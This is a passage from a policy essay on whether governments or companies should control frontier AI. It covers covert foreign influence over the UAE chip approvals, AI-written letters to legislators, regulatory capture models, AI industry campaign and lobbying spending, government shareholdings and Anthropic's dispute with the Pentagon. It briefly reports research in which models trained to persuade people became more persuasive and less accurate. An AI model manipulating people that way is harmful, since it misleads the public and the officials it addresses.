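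Nobody has shown that anyone offered chips in return for money. The New York Times examined the Binance investment and the chip framework in September 2025 and found no evidence of an explicit exchange, according to its article, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*. The reporters had interviewed more than 75 people, according to Common Dreams, but they did not yet know about the 49% stake.

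There are also respectable reasons for the approvals. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the July rule, cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its help in a recent operation against Iran and its improved export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading critic of the deal, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chips were a reward for supporting the war in Iran. Such a bargain between governments may be unwise, but it isn't a hidden benefit to an official.

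Comparisons with other countries weaken the case against the 2025 approval. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received permission for the same number of chips on the same day as G42. In November 2026 the government approved 300,000 for Qatar, as The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reported, though American-owned data centres will use up to 200,000 of them. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Gulf money has reached the Trump family in other ways. *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies*, a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, mentions a Trump golf resort in Qatar and a Saudi fund's $2 billion investment with Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner.

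The July 2026 rule is harder to explain by comparison. It put the UAE in a group of countries with easy access to sensitive American goods. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren points out that the UAE is the only member of that group outside all four international export-control agreements. She also cites a Politico report that the administration overruled its career staff, who had warned that the technology could reach China. An approval against staff advice is more suspicious than one the staff recommended, although overruling staff is legal and sometimes right.

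The Senate Democrats' list of ten American decisions that helped the UAE is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The report doesn't list any decisions that went against the UAE for comparison, and one of the ten is an announcement by G42 itself. The report says only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a corrupt scheme, and a list like this can support little more than that.

The usual ways to detect influence have been weak throughout. The company was private, so it didn't have to disclose its owners, and the government can issue export-control rules without the usual public comment. Meanwhile, the relationship has deepened. The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) reports that Tahnoon and his co-investors also hold 49% of the company through which World Liberty is seeking a bank charter. A federal regulator had given the bank preliminary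 approval a few weeks earlier.

More evidence may emerge soon. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), a shareholder of Circle, a rival digital-currency company, sued in October 2026, alleging that the Emirati deals breached the constitutional ban on officials taking benefits from foreign states. Democrats also plan to investigate once they control Congress in January. But Gulf governments hold many of the private messages Democrats want, and diplomats expect them to refuse to hand these over.

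### Company leaders are exposed too

Private control of frontier AI would not remove the problem of covert influence, because foreign governments can also use personal relationships to influence company executives in secret.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Newsweek reported that he also defended Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Senators intend to keep investigating.

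Of the four steps, only access is clear from the public evidence. The evidence establishes a relationship and a suspicion, but not that the other person worked for China, that Huang passed on any secrets or that Nvidia changed any decision.

The affair is still relevant to who should control frontier AI. Government employees with security clearances generally have to report close contacts with foreigners, while a company chief without a clearance does not. But presidents and members of Congress get access to secrets by winning elections, without the vetting that their staff go through. An AI company's leaders may therefore be about as exposed to secret influence as the politicians who would replace them, and less exposed than the politicians' staff might suppose. The reform-first argument needs to compare the two groups, and a list of corrupt officials covers only the government side.

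### Letters written by AI

AI could also make it easier to reach officials under a false identity. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. The emails appeared to come from constituents and covered issues such as gun control, schools and health care.

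In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators' offices replied to letters written by GPT-3 and by people. The response rate for GPT-3's letters was less than two percentage points lower, and on gun control the rates were almost identical. GPT-3 was a poor writer by current standards, so the gap would probably be smaller now. But aides often write the replies, and a reply is weak evidence that a letter could change a legislator's vote.

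Later research has mostly measured how well AI persuades the public. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with a model changed opinions considerably more than a written message did, and training a model to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results may not carry over to officials, who get professional advice and face organised opposition.

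People can deceive officials on a large scale without AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Many reused the same few texts, which made them easier to spot. AI can write each comment differently, which removes that clue.

### Weighing evidence of hidden influence

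There must be more cases of secret influence than are known, and some come to light only after a state collapses. In 1972 West Germany's chancellor, Willy Brandt, survived a no-confidence vote because the opposition fell two votes short. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote after reunification that his service had paid an opposition member 50,000 marks to help save Brandt. Voters can't wait for such disclosures before deciding who should control frontier AI.

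It would be a mistake, though, to treat a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. If finding evidence would make someone more confident that an official was corrupt, then a serious search that finds nothing should make them less confident. How much less depends on how good the search was. Let *h* be the initial probability of hidden influence and *q* the probability that a search would find it if it existed. After a search finds nothing, and assuming that searches never produce false evidence, the probability is

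*h*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *hq*).

Suppose *h* is 20%. If a search with a 50% chance of success finds nothing, the probability falls to about 11%. If the search had only a 5% chance of success, the probability falls only to about 19%. Secrecy therefore hurts honest officials too, because a weak investigation can do little to clear them.

An executive order of 20 November 2026 made some searches harder. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to follow its instructions on withholding communications it considers privileged. IBTimes UK's *Trump Jr.'s Investment Firm Faces Expanded Probe* reports that contractors who disobey could lose their contracts. The administration says it is protecting confidential information, while Representative Jamie Raskin, a senior Democrat, calls the order unlawful. AI developers that sell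 to the government would presumably have to comply too. The order lowers *q*, though it isn't evidence that anyone is corrupt.

A favourable decision is also weak evidence of improper influence if it was likely anyway. Suppose the UAE had a 70% chance of getting chips without improper influence and a 95% chance with it. If an observer initially saw a 20% chance of improper influence, learning that the UAE got the chips should raise that estimate to only about 25%. Suppose instead that a particular concession had a 5% chance without improper influence and a 30% chance with it. Learning that it was granted should raise the same initial estimate to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the exceptional terms of July 2026 deserve more attention than the approval of 2025.

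In the Emirati case, several findings would support the allegation:

- messages or testimony in which someone tied the investment to the chips
- proof that the investors knowingly paid far more than the stake was worth
- records showing that officials overruled their staff without giving a reason, and did so for the UAE but not for similar countries

Other findings would count against it. Internal documents might show that officials had settled on the policy before the investment, or that the decisive arguments concerned Iran and China. Countries with no financial ties to the Trump family might have received equally generous terms for similar military help. An investigation with access to the private messages might find no link. A refusal to release them would prove little, since governments guard their correspondence for many reasons.

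The wider claim that officials are too exposed to covert influence to control frontier AI needs evidence from more than one scandal. Investigators could get some by auditing officials chosen at random, rather than only those who already looked suspicious. If thorough audits kept finding undisclosed payments and foreign contacts, the case for reform before control would be considerably stronger. If they found very few, or if similar audits of AI company executives found just as many, covert influence would be a poor reason to prefer private control while waiting for reform.

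## How AI companies can capture the officials who oversee them

Most of what companies do to win officials over is legal, so even a perfect audit for secret payments would miss it. An AI company can openly fund a campaign, hire a senator's former aide or lend an agency its expertise. The officials may end up serving the industry while believing that they serve the public.

### The theory of capture

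The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* is the classic account of capture. Stigler argued that industries usually get hold of the regulation that governs them and shape it to suit themselves, whereas many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. A government can tax, subsidise, license and forbid, so every industry has reason to want its help, and politicians need the money and votes that an industry can supply. The article has become closely identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

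Small groups have an advantage in this contest. Suppose a rule gives ten companies $1 billion between them and costs 100 million households $10 each. Each company gains $100 million and will pay for lobbyists, but hardly any household will spend a day fighting over $10. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this step in Stigler's argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups organise more easily than others.

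Another essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaims, and frontier AI fits his theory only partly. There are few developers and the affected public is very large, as Stigler would expect. But the developers want different rules. OpenAI prefers purely federal regulation, while Anthropic supports tougher state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed': AI giants are funding ad wars in races* (2026). They also face well-organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, and any of them might try to sway a central AI regulator. An agency that kept AI out of legal work to protect lawyers' fees would be just as captured as one that ignored a dangerous model.

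### What it takes to keep an official honest

Stigler treated the government more or less as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models the legislature and the agency separately, along with a firm. The firm knows things about itself that the legislature doesn't, such as its true costs, and the agency sometimes finds them out. The agency can then report what it found or pretend that it found nothing, but it can't fabricate evidence.

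If the finding would cost the firm money, the firm will offer the official something to keep quiet. Part of the offer is lost on the way, because a company can't simply send a cheque. It has to use favours or a future job, which are worth less to the official than they cost the company. Let *B* be the firm's gain from concealment, *k* the share of that gain that can reach the official, and *W* the official's reward for reporting. Honesty pays when

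*W* > *kB*.

Suppose an agency official discovers a flaw that would cost a developer $1 billion if reported, and the developer can get 10% of that amount to the official. The reward for reporting the flaw would then have to exceed $100 million, which a civil servant on $200,000 a year would need 500 years to earn. The threshold could easily be higher. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, so a finding that cut either company's value by 1% would cost its owners about $10 billion and raise the threshold to about $1 billion.

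A penalty for concealment can replace some or all of the reward, but only if someone is likely to discover the concealment. If the chance of discovery is *q* and the penalty is *F*, the condition becomes *W* + *qF* > *kB*. With no reward and a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty in the example would have to hurt as much as losing $1 billion. No official could pay a fine that large, which is one reason to use prison sentences.

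Adding more officials is cheaper. If ten people independently hold the same evidence, the firm has to bribe all of them, and a reward of just over $10 million each is enough to make that unprofitable, assuming the ten don't negotiate a joint deal. For the same reason, the people who bribed Menendez got the most from him where he could act alone.

These thresholds apply to the least scrupulous official. Many people would report a dangerous flaw for an ordinary salary, and an agency that selects for them needs much smaller incentives. The model is most useful for comparing remedies, since a reform has to raise the reward or the risk of discovery, or lower *B* or *k*.

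Laffont and Tirole recommend giving interest groups less to gain or lose from the agency's decision. For frontier AI, the law could respond to a failed safety test with a short delay and a repair instead of a ban. The company would then have less reason to hide the result, but also less reason to avoid building a dangerous model.

They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the regulator's ignorance. A company that wants to keep information from coming out only needs the official to do nothing, while a safety group that wants disclosure needs evidence to exist. If this carries over to AI, capture will mostly consist of agencies failing to run tests or send warnings, which is hard for outsiders to notice.

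### Campaign money

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports a randomised experiment on whether donors get more access to officials. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment measured meetings, not votes, so it doesn't show how much donors change policy, but officials who mostly meet donors will hear mainly donors' views.

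AI-focused committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 American elections, according to filings up to election day (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. Most of these committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates.

Two camps that disagree about regulation spent most of the money. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's breakdown of the federal spending between them, based on filings up to 20 October. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's* (2026) gives the sums for California's legislature.

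| Committees | Main known funders | Stated aim | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light national rules that override state laws | About $34 million, federal |
| Public First and other groups that want stronger safeguards | Anthropic, among others | Stricter rules and more power for states | About $39 million, federal |
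| California Leads | Meta and Google | No particular issue | $17 million, state |
| Meta's own California committee | Meta | Lawmakers receptive to AI innovation | $2.6 million, state |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers and leading individuals to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Meta put $65 million into super PACs and later got $25 million back, as Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. This restriction has some value, but a nonprofit that can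 pay its other expenses with Anthropic's money has more of its remaining funds left for campaigns.

The committee totals also leave out personal giving to parties and candidates. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, gave more than $445 million during the election cycle. That is over five times what all the AI committees spent on federal races. Musk's interests go well beyond AI, but an official deciding whether xAI may release a model will know that the company's owner is the country's largest donor.

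The spending achieved few of its aims. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary for a House seat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, though crypto companies supplied most of the committees' money.

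In California, by contrast, almost all the candidates backed by technology money won, including at least nine Democrats whom business groups supported, often against opponents with union backing. State races get less attention than Senate races, and advertising probably has more effect when voters know little about the candidates.

Defeats in famous races are weak evidence that the money has no influence. Of the 171 contests in which crypto and AI committees spent, White classes 105 as safe. Candidates in safe races don't need advertisements to win, so the likely purpose is goodwill, which led to many meetings in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. The spending may also create fear that a table of wins and losses would not show. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill may remember the $8 million spent against Bores. The November results should have reduced this fear, since candidates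 who attacked the industry did well.

### Lobbyists and jobs after office

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million, a difference Infobae attributes to the companies' different accounting methods.

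Larger technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

OpenAI lobbied on subjects including cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and mechanisms for AI safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which cites The Verge. The company was therefore helping to shape tests that its own models would face. There is a good reason to allow this, because OpenAI knows more about those models than anyone in Congress does.

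These sums are tiny for companies worth a trillion dollars or more. If so little money could buy favourable policy, companies should be spending far more on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about political spending in 1972. Lobbying may achieve less than its critics fear, or companies may have cheaper ways to get what they want.

A job after office is one of those ways, and it is an almost ideal form of payment in Laffont and Tirole's model because it is legal, arrives long after the decision, and doesn't have to be promised. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and bigger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

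The lobbyists' knowledge of policy didn't change when the senator left, so about a quarter of their revenue seems to have depended on the connection itself. The study doesn't establish that the connection changed any law, because clients may overpay for access. The prospect of a private job also doesn't always make officials lenient. A company may prefer to hire a regulator who has mastered the rules by enforcing them, which would reward diligence. Long bans on taking such jobs would reduce *k*, but they would also discourage engineers from joining government agencies, which are already short of them.

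### Expertise and a shared outlook

An agency that can't test a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in fast-changing industries with concentrated resources, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the companies they are supposed to oversee. The paper presents this as a warning to lawmakers who are in a hurry to regulate, but the same reasoning supports spending more on the government's own experts.

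The United States spends very little on the officials who oversee AI companies. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $15 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency has found something worth hiding. But a company doesn't need to pay for silence if its regulator can't afford to find anything, so keeping an agency's budget small may be the cheapest way to capture it.

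Officials can also come to share the industry's views. They read the same research and attend the same conferences as the people who build the models, whom they often admire. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine companies' control of information. Seven said that officials deferred to high-status people in the industry. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler had expected industries to seek regulation that protected them from competitors.

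The seventeen interviews record what informed people suspected in 2024 but don't measure how often capture occurred. Capture through a shared outlook is particularly hard to diagnose, because an official who agrees with a company may have been persuaded by a good argument. A useful check is whether the official sides with the company against independent experts more often than the evidence warrants.

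Some of the measures Kornbluh describes would work even if no one became more honest. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign the testers who examine a model before release, so a tester couldn't win business by being lenient. Kornbluh also wants an agency with its own source of funding, and strict rules that take effect automatically if it misses a deadline. Because those rules would apply whenever the agency stayed silent, a company would gain much less from buying an official's silence.

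### When the government owns part of the company

Buying shares in companies changes the government's own incentives. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that regulates companies while owning some of them to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams", CBS News reported. Some Democrats in Congress worry that there is no adequate safeguard to stop the government's existing investments from influencing its decisions on permits and other regulation.

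In the capture model, government ownership of an AI company gives the people who set the official's reward their own reason to prefer silence. In the earlier example, the legislature wanted the billion-dollar flaw reported and only had to make the official want the same. But if the government owns 5% of the company, reporting the flaw costs the Treasury $50 million, and if it owns half, the cost is $500 million. The company still has as much reason to bribe the official, because if it uses its own money, the government shares the cost of the bribe as well as the gain.

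OpenAI's talks about a 5% government stake show how an American government could lose money by asking for a model to be delayed. News of the talks came out on 2 July 2026, as Abdullahi reported, only days after OpenAI had delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The timing doesn't show that one caused the other. But suppose the government had already held the shares, and the delay had cut the value of a trillion-dollar company by 2%. The public's stake would have lost $1 billion. That loss would have been visible the same day, but nobody could have identified the accident that the delay might have prevented.

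The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known American case of an agency with conflicting duties. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's reactors. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, which considered larger reactors, raised the worst case to about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the update until 1973, when it faced a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

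The figures were for an extreme accident in which the safeguards had failed, and the commission had some reason to fear that readers would take them for a forecast. Even so, hiding them was almost exactly the concealment that Laffont and Tirole later modelled. No company had to pay the commission to do it, because the commission wanted nuclear power to grow and knew that the figures would hurt that growth.

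In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an agency for energy research. The split removed the legal conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but the new regulator inherited many of the old commission's staff and habits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Likewise, a separately managed fund for AI shares would remove one motive for leniency without changing how the regulators think.

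The commission mostly promoted power companies without owning them, so its record suggests that a government can have this conflict without holding any shares. American officials already want domestic AI companies to beat China's and to support the stock market. A 5% stake would strengthen those motives, but perhaps only slightly.

Supporters of ownership reply that an owner can get information and rights that a regulator lacks. A director can learn of a dangerous training run while it is still a plan, whereas a regulator may hear of it from the news. An owner can also act without proving that anyone broke a rule, as the government can with its golden share in US Steel. In the model's terms, an owner may discover the flaw on its own and not need an honest official to report it.

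The benefit of a government stake depends on its terms. A stake in OpenAI on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel would create the conflict of interest without providing the access. A board seat would also have limits, because American company law requires directors to be loyal to the company and its shareholders. A government appointee who learned of a dangerous flaw in a board meeting might not be free to tell the regulator.

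Congress could also give a regulator most of the same access by law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants it doesn't own. Inspectors stationed at frontier AI developers could see training runs and test results at every company, including those in which the government held no shares, and the Treasury would lose no money when they reported a problem. They would still need the technical skill to understand what they saw and enough independence from the companies to report it.

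## How voters, legislatures and courts hold officials to account

An inspector's report changes little unless voters, legislators or judges can punish the officials who ignore it.

### Elections as a threat

The economist Robert Barro, in *The Control of Politicians* (1973), and the political scientist John Ferejohn, in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), treated representatives as agents whom voters hire. These agents have their own aims, and voters see only part of what they do. In Ferejohn's model, voters set a standard and re-elect any incumbent who meets it. If the standard is too high, incumbents give up on re-election and take whatever they can. Voters who set it too low get worse government than they could have had.

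In a simplified version, an official can take a private gain *b* at the public's expense. Let *q* be the chance that voters find out and remove the official, *d* the official's discount on the future (not the risk of disaster, as in the earlier example), and *V* the value of staying in office. The official forgoes the gain when

*b* ≤ *qdV*.

With *V* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, an official who runs a 50% risk of discovery and removal resists any gain up to 4.5. If secrecy cuts that risk to 10%, the limit falls to 0.9, and the official will accept gains between 0.9 and 4.5 that used to be too risky, without having become any greedier.

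In a final term *V* is zero, and so is the limit. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), found in audits of Brazilian towns that mayors who could run again misappropriated about 27% less than mayors who couldn't. American presidents can win only two elections, so Trump is now in his final term. The formula leaves out that presidents also care about their party, their reputation and staying out of prison. But the Supreme Court reduced the risk of prison in 2024, when it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

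In the example, an official would take any gain above 9 even if certain to lose office, so disclosure could not deter an official offered a prize that large. The public would have to shrink the prize, perhaps by dividing control among several bodies, or add penalties beyond losing office.

Control of frontier AI might also reduce the chance of removal. Suppose control is worth 6 to an official whose *q* is 0.8. The limit is 7.2, so the official would not benefit from taking control. But if the official could use the models to watch journalists or steer what voters read, *q* might drop to 0.3 after the takeover. The limit would then be 2.7, and the official would benefit from taking control.

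The formula assumes that every official is equally selfish. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1999 that voters also try to pick honest people. An honest president won't abuse a final term. But voters can only judge honesty from what they see, so secrecy makes them worse at both choosing and punishing officials.

### Whose preferences policy follows

Ferejohn added that an incumbent can play groups of voters off against one another if each group votes based on its own benefits, so it matters which voters officials respond to. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose preferences policy follows in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded major interest groups' positions,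 and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well on its own, but its estimated effect was close to zero once they controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

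Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations suggesting that the method badly underestimates the influence of the middle. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that policy would end up near what the middle wanted even if officials listened only to the rich. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%.

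Gilens and Page answered that agreement isn't the same as influence, because people who get what they want only when richer people want it too will lose when their interests diverge. I find this persuasive as a point about democracy, but given the near-even split on disputed questions, I find it hard to believe that the middle has no influence at all. Interests may diverge on frontier AI, since a strict safety rule could lower the value of shares that are mostly owned by affluent people.

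The data also exclude the hardest cases. Pollsters can't ask the public about a programme that the government is hiding.

### Oversight of secret programmes

Congress funded the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, without most members knowing what it was for. In 1944 officials told three House leaders and four senators about the bomb. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about a mysterious plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did. Truman had good reason to trust Stimson in wartime, but as a result Congress's best-known investigator of military spending did not examine one of the largest projects.

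In 1946 Congress tried a stronger arrangement, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and its own staff. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could also write legislation, so its members could act on the secrets they learned. But they became enthusiasts for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and often pushed the commission to expand faster. Their access made them more likely to discover a problem, but it didn't make them want to stop it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

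The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight of the 535 members of Congress: the four party leaders and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. George W. Bush's administration briefed a similarly small group on its warrantless eavesdropping. After one briefing in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president by hand that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public learned of the programme from The New York Times more than two years later.

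A legislator who got a similar briefing about a frontier model would probably need technical help even more than Rockefeller did. Members can reveal secrets in Congress without fear of prosecution, as Senator Mike Gravel did in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Few do, partly because they would expect to lose access to further secrets.

Secrecy can also delay discovery until it is too late to punish anyone. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor injected plutonium into 18 patients, apparently without telling most of them what it was. In an April 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". A House subcommittee described the injections in 1986, but its account got little attention. They became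 a scandal in 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified some of the patients. A presidential committee then found records of about 4,000 government radiation experiments on people, many of them low-risk.

An official who discounts the future by 10% a year gives a penalty 39 years away less than 2% of its full weight. The responsible officials had left office long before 1986, so voters could not remove them.

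### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Courts can act even when voters are unaware of a problem and legislators are indifferent to it, as long as someone with a grievance sues. Their most important test so far in frontier AI is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

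American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine finds and kills a target without human intervention. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

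That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision and that surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind.

Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who drafted much of the administration's AI action plan, said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that agencies can legally buy location data that phone apps collect, and that the law often doesn't count this as surveillance. The main protection has been a shortage of analysts to read the data, and AI removes that shortage.

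Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing media reports, identifies the operation as Maduro's capture. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Michael also objected to an offer Anthropic had made in December to consider exceptions to its two limits in real time. Anthropic presented the offer as flexibility, but Michael saw it as a demand that the military get a company's approval during operations.

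On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

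Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

### Two designations and two rulings

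The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
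| Effect now | None | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and struck down the designation and Hegseth's contractor ban in August. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that Lin gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself: the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and exceeded the law on supply-chain risks.

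The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which came after both the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but the government later abandoned that claim. The remaining reason was a loss of "trust", which the memo blamed largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but couldn't impose much wider penalties on one that had criticised it.

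The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the likely harm to one company fairly contained, and they didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. In September the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude within the meaning of section 4713 because it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought motive irrelevant. They did not dispute the California ruling, because that case involved a law about adversaries.

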